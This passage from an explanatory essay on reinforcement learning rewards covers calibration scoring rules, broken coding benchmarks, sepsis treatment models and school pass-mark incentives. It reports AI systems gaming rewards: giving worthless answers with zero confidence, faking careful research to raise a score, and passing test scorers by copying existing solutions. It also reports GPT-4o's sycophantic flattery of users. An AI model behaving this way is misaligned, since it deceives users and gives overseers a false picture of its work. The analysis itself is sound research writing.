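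The evidence that binary rewards cause overconfidence is weaker. The model was very overconfident before any reinforcement learning. Binary training lowered its calibration error on the training task because accuracy rose toward confidence that was already too high. On other tasks the error grew by 0.06 and 0.04, but when the researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models, it grew by 0.01 or less. The binary reward clearly failed to correct the overconfidence. After HotpotQA training, the model put nearly all its confidences between 0.9 and 1, and they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

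The reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did. The binary-trained model had never practised stating a confidence, and instructions to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

### How a logarithmic score rewarded worthless answers

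The Brier score is not the only proper scoring rule. A logarithmic score adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It also makes honesty the best strategy for any given answer, but it penalises confident errors without limit, and this affects which answer the model should give. Stated honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

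on average, using natural logarithms. This is about −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so a model does better to give one unless it has an answer that is more than about 65% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues compared training with the logarithmic and Brier scores in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, and state zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration. After training with the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02.

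The same logarithmic reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA, where the model reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07. The reward is still flawed, but training may not lead a model to exploit the flaw. Rewarding calibration alone was riskier. When the researchers continued training the binary-trained HotpotQA model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

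### Rewarding abstention separately

Several groups have proposed three-valued rewards, which give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value in between for "I don't know". Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. Accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with the Brier reward, but calibration error was 0.31, only slightly lower than after binary training. They explain that a model trained this way can learn whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but gains nothing by distinguishing 60% from 95%.

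This comparison puts the three-valued reward at a disadvantage. The model trained with it had not learned to state confidences, but the researchers told it never to abstain and asked it for a confidence anyway. The result does not show whether the model had learned to abstain at the right times.

A reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem in 10% of attempts. Trying earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0.5, so the model learns to try less often. Once every rollout in a group abstains, GRPO makes no update, even if practice would have raised the success rate to 90%. Damani and colleagues consider these rewards better suited to teaching abstention than to improving accuracy. A designer who wants both could train for accuracy first.

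### Confidence in the reasoning

A right answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and neither a binary reward nor the Brier version penalises this. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, a in its answer and r in its reasoning. They start from the reward used by Damani and colleagues and subtract a further penalty:

- λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

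The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. A right answer gets the highest reward when the two confidences agree, and a wrong answer is penalized more if the model's confidence in its reasoning was high. The program still checks only the final answer, so r is the model's own estimate, and nothing verifies the reasoning steps.

The researchers trained three models on mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy and then calibration error, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks or six others.

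| Model and tasks | Binary reward | Reward with Brier score | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% / 0.40 | 54.8% / 0.22 | 56.5% / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 47.6% / 0.50 | 46.0% / 0.20 | 47.3% / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% / 0.32 | 66.0% / 0.16 | 66.1% / 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 47.2% / 0.48 | 51.0% / 0.22 | 51.6% / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% / 0.35 | 52.1% / 0.29 | 56.7% / 0.25 |
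| Llama-8B, other tasks | 40.5% / 0.53 | 42.1% / 0.28 | 43.3% / 0.19 |

These runs confirm that a Brier term improves calibration, but they suggest that it reduces accuracy more than the original results indicated. On mathematics, the Brier reward lowered accuracy by 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 7 on Llama-8B. Lee and Lee tested it against their own method and used harder benchmarks, which may explain some of the gap with the original results. The proof that the best policy is accurate does not guarantee that training will reach that policy.

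RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error throughout, but stating true confidence no longer maximizes its reward. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. Smaller constants reduce this bias but don't remove it. These models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so the bias towards lower confidence could explain part of the improvement there.

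### Questions with no agreed answer

All these experiments used questions with a reference answer, so a program or a judge could decide whether z was 1 or 0. The experiments do not show whether a model can learn to state its confidence when it writes an essay, makes a diagnosis that doctors dispute or gives policy advice. If 60% of qualified readers would accept an argument, a stated confidence of 60% could be a good forecast of their votes, but a user could not tell from it whether the argument is sound.

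When the judge makes mistakes, the Brier term teaches the model to predict whether the judge will accept an answer, rather than whether the answer is good. The judge in the earlier example accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 30% of good ones, so if an answer has a 90% chance of being good, the reward is highest when the model states 64% confidence.

A single confidence score is less useful for a long answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any false statement, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 36%. A model that gives 36% as its confidence in the whole biography is perfectly calibrated, but the reader still does not know which claims to check.

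## What systems in use have shown

Records from systems in use seldom prove that one feature of a reward, such as having only two values, caused what happened. In an experiment, a researcher can change only the reward and compare the results, but people who run a chatbot, a hospital or a school system usually change several things at once and cannot repeat the same month with one of those changes removed. Their records are still valuable because the stakes are real and unplanned effects appear in them.

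### Thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

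OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

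Changes that look harmless separately can together make flattering answers more common. As an invented example, suppose the main reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.10 on average. A new signal then shifts the reward 0.06 towards the flattering answer, and a second change shifts it by another 0.06. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.04, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so training makes it more common.

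This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare models trained with and without each change. Its first statement had given a simpler explanation, which was too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because some of them measured user approval, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. Before the release, the company let a small number of users try the model and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the new version. Automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it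 because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two-valued format was probably a minor cause. Users who enjoy flattery would also give a flattering answer more stars on a five-star scale, and the model might have learned more about how to please them from the finer scale. A yes/no signal could have worked against flattery if trained reviewers had used it to judge whether each answer was honest. Who gave the feedback, and when, mattered more than the format. Users can click right after reading an answer, before they find out whether the advice was good.

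Neither a thumbs up nor a single star rating shows which quality the user liked, so asking separately about pleasure and usefulness would help more than adding levels to the rating. The remedy in OpenAI's first statement was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This also changes what the company measures, without specifying how many values the signal has.

### When tests reject correct repairs

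Software tests do not depend on anyone's approval, so a model cannot pass them through flattery. The tests sometimes give wrong results for other reasons, which OpenAI has documented in two audits of widely used coding benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a report of a real bug and the code from before the fix, then proposes a change without seeing the tests. The change counts as correct only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests for unrelated features still pass. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones.

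Many faults survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because the engineers examined only difficult problems. The faulty problems they found make up about 16% of the full set, and the problems they did not examine may contain more.

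One faulty problem requires a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original repair introduced, but the description doesn't include that name. A correct repair that calls the function something else therefore fails. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests check all three fixes even though the description covers only one of the bugs.

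Tests like these would be a poor source of reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Pylint problem and four are correct, but only one of those uses the required name. GRPO would reinforce that attempt and discourage the other three correct repairs as strongly as the four real failures. The multiplier for this group in the earlier formula for a fallible judge is 0.25. If no attempt used the name, the group would produce no update. The tests for the next problem may be perfect, and an average error rate for the whole benchmark would hide that difference.

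The tests could also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A reward for passing would reinforce that recall, which is of little use for fixing a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

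OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, and some task descriptions were vague or misleading.

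Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, a model that passed none of them could score at most 72.6%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56. Lenient tests are one possible explanation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found that excessive leniency was the most common fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that agents have also satisfied automatic scorers in unintended ways, such as copying existing solutions from a project's history.

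Like a low pass mark, a lenient test rewards an incomplete repair as much as a complete one. Neither audit measured what happens to a model trained on such tests, but the faults probably occur in training sets built from the same kind of material. OpenAI explains that programmers write these tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

### A stable run that learned nothing

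Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a project that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench problems. The model worked on each bug by running commands in an isolated environment, and it received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they did not. Within about 30 training steps, its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens.

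Over five more versions, Verma made training stable. One change added partial rewards based on the length of the model's output, the number of commands it ran and whether it changed any code. These let GRPO make updates where the binary reward had produced none. The last version ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but it did not learn to fix more bugs. The mean reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The partial rewards were for activity, as were those Li and Shi gave a model for running tests and making edits.

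A 5% rate alone does not explain the failure. If every problem had a 5% chance of success, about a third of groups of eight would include at least one success. Clay and colleagues' model learned its film quotation from a starting rate of about 3.5%. But passing one test is easier than fixing the bug, which usually requires passing all of them. The passes may also have come from only a few problems. Verma notes that the highest rewards came from the same problems throughout.

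Verma names several other causes, including the small training set, the model's limited ability and the lack of any signal about which of about ten turns had mattered. Some of the tests may also have rejected correct repairs, judging by OpenAI's audit. The project's results don't show which of these causes were responsible for the failure. Verma also concludes that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has and does not add new ones. One failed run cannot establish that, and results on the Manufactoria puzzles are evidence against it as a general rule.

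### A better score and worse answers

A second project in Verma's book shows that a graded reward can fail too. In it, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward was the F1 score of its answer, plus a bonus for using words from the passages it had retrieved, minus penalties for making many searches, repeating a search or writing a malformed command.

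At step 500 of training, the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen to 19.9%. Its answers looked well supported by the retrieved text, though it made only about one search per question. Each part of the reward counted whether or not the answer was right, so the model could raise its score by appearing to research carefully. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum response length did not prevent another collapse.

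Verma then multiplied the rewards and penalties for behaviour by

F1 · sigmoid(F1)

This factor is 0 when the answer shares no words with the reference, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. If the behaviour terms add up to 0.5, an answer that shares no words with the reference gets 0.5 under the original reward and 0 under the new one. Wrong answers that share some words with the reference are still rewarded, however. "Pierre Curie", the wrong answer in the earlier example, has an F1 of 0.5 and would receive 31% of the behaviour terms.

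Verma reports that this change stopped the model from gaming the reward. In a later comparison, a version without the change did worse, and a version that used F1 alone collapsed. The component tests were less conclusive because a run without the reward for using retrieved text ran out of memory before it finished, and Verma stopped another early.

Explanations of this kind can miss other causes, as an earlier part of the project shows. Training with a reward for correct answers alone had stopped improving the model, and Verma attributed this partly to the reward's lack of guidance on how to search. But the model had also been running out of turns. Allowing four turns raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that required several searches. If the reward had changed at the same time, the whole gain might have been credited to the new reward.

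### Survival as the only reward in sepsis treatment

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which learned doses from past patients' records. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful recommendations from intensive-care data.

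The system could not experiment on patients, so it learned from records of doctors' past decisions. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods, grouped the measurements into 750 typical conditions, and grouped the doses into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. From the records, they estimated how often each combination led from one condition to another. They then calculated which doses had the best expected outcome. The only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if they died. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a related system with the same kind of final reward and five levels for each treatment.

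The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, patients whose doses were closest to the recommendations had the best survival, and outcomes were worse when doses differed more.

That pattern can appear even if the recommendations have no value. Suppose mildly ill patients receive one unit of a drug and 5% of them die, severely ill patients receive four units and 40% die, and the drug has no effect. A rule that recommends one unit for everyone will look excellent, because mortality is 5% among patients who received the recommended dose and 40% among those who received three units more. The AI Clinician took recorded signs of severity into account, which avoids the crudest version of this mistake. But doctors also respond to things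 nobody records, such as how a patient looks. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, points out that these systems are built on the assumption that the records contain everything relevant, which is rarely true. It advises treating most of their recommendations as hypotheses.

Past records also include few patients whose treatment matched a new plan from start to finish. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each of ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would have received the recommended dose every time. Statistical methods can give such patients more weight, but an estimate that depends on a handful of people is unreliable.

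Most patients survive, so success is common here. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that systems of this kind could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%. With 87% of patients surviving, the final reward carries about 0.56 bits, far more than many of the rewards that stalled language models. But it is hard to work out from that reward how each dose affected the patient, because many survivors would have lived under several different treatments, and some patients would have died under any of them. The same paper calls the effect of treatment on individual outcomes "largely unknowable", which is a reason for caution about the mortality estimate it cites. The reward is also the same for a patient who goes home healthy and one who survives with lasting organ damage.

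Yu and Huang (2023) later changed this design in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. They built a reward from factors linked to death and from indicators in treatment guidelines, so that the system got feedback on treatment before the final outcome. They also proposed a new way to evaluate the learned policy from old records. As with other intermediate rewards, the system may improve these measures without helping the patient.

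In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the system chose doses on a continuous scale and distinguished three classes of vasopressor. Its fluid doses were close to those doctors had given. The paper reports that mortality was mostly lower when doctors' choices were close to the model's, but the same hidden differences between patients could produce this result, and a finer dose scale does not remove that confounding.

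*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards for a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. A separate safety check is useful because a policy can score well on average survival and still recommend a dangerous dose in an unusual case. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how critical-care physicians respond to AI advice. Experts scored the quality of each combination of doses on a grid, and the study used these scores to evaluate the physicians' decisions. The scores can distinguish a reasonable choice from a very poor one without waiting to see whether a patient lives, though they depend on the experts being right. The study also reports how often physicians chose the highest-scoring treatment, a measure that again counts every other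 choice as a miss.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools provide field evidence of how people respond to being judged by a pass rate. The No Child Left Behind Act, a United States law that took effect in 2002, held schools responsible for the share of pupils who reached a set level of proficiency in reading and mathematics. Chicago had introduced a similar policy in 1996. Under such a rule, a pupil's progress improves the school's result only if it brings the pupil up to the required level, so the same gain can count for a pupil just below that level but not for one far below it.

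Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied both reforms in Chicago's public schools. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the least academically advantaged. Because the required standard differed between grades and years, the researchers could compare the effects of higher and lower standards. Their results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the current standard.

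The threshold arithmetic predicts this. Suppose extra teaching raises a pupil's expected score by a fifth of the standard deviation of that pupil's results. The chance of passing rises by about 8 percentage points for a pupil whose expected score is exactly on the line, but by only about 0.1 points for one whose expected score is three standard deviations below it. A school that aimed only to raise its pass rate would spend its limited teaching time on the first pupil. Neal and Schanzenbach could see who had been left out because they had the pupils' scores, whereas the pass rate alone would have shown only an improvement.

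This evidence is stronger than the account of one software update because it covers two reforms and several standards. It still does not isolate the effect of the pass mark, because each reform changed more than how schools counted results. Studies of similar policies elsewhere have disagreed about which pupils gain most.

A school's pass rate closely resembles a thresholded reward in one respect. The pass rate is an average over many pupils, as a model's success rate is an average over many problems, and a small improvement raises either rate most when the pupil or problem is near the threshold. Qu and colleagues saw something similar when problems their model could already sometimes solve slowed its progress on much harder ones.

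But teachers know where the line is and can decide in advance whom to help, whereas a policy gradient update depends only on the rewards of the sampled rollouts. Teachers may also help a pupil who has no chance of passing because they care about that pupil, while GRPO makes no update from a group of failures with equal rewards. Time spent with one pupil also usually leaves less for the others, but an update on one problem can improve a model's answers to many others. Training near the line may therefore eventually help with problems far below it, as training on the smaller star graphs did for the larger ones.
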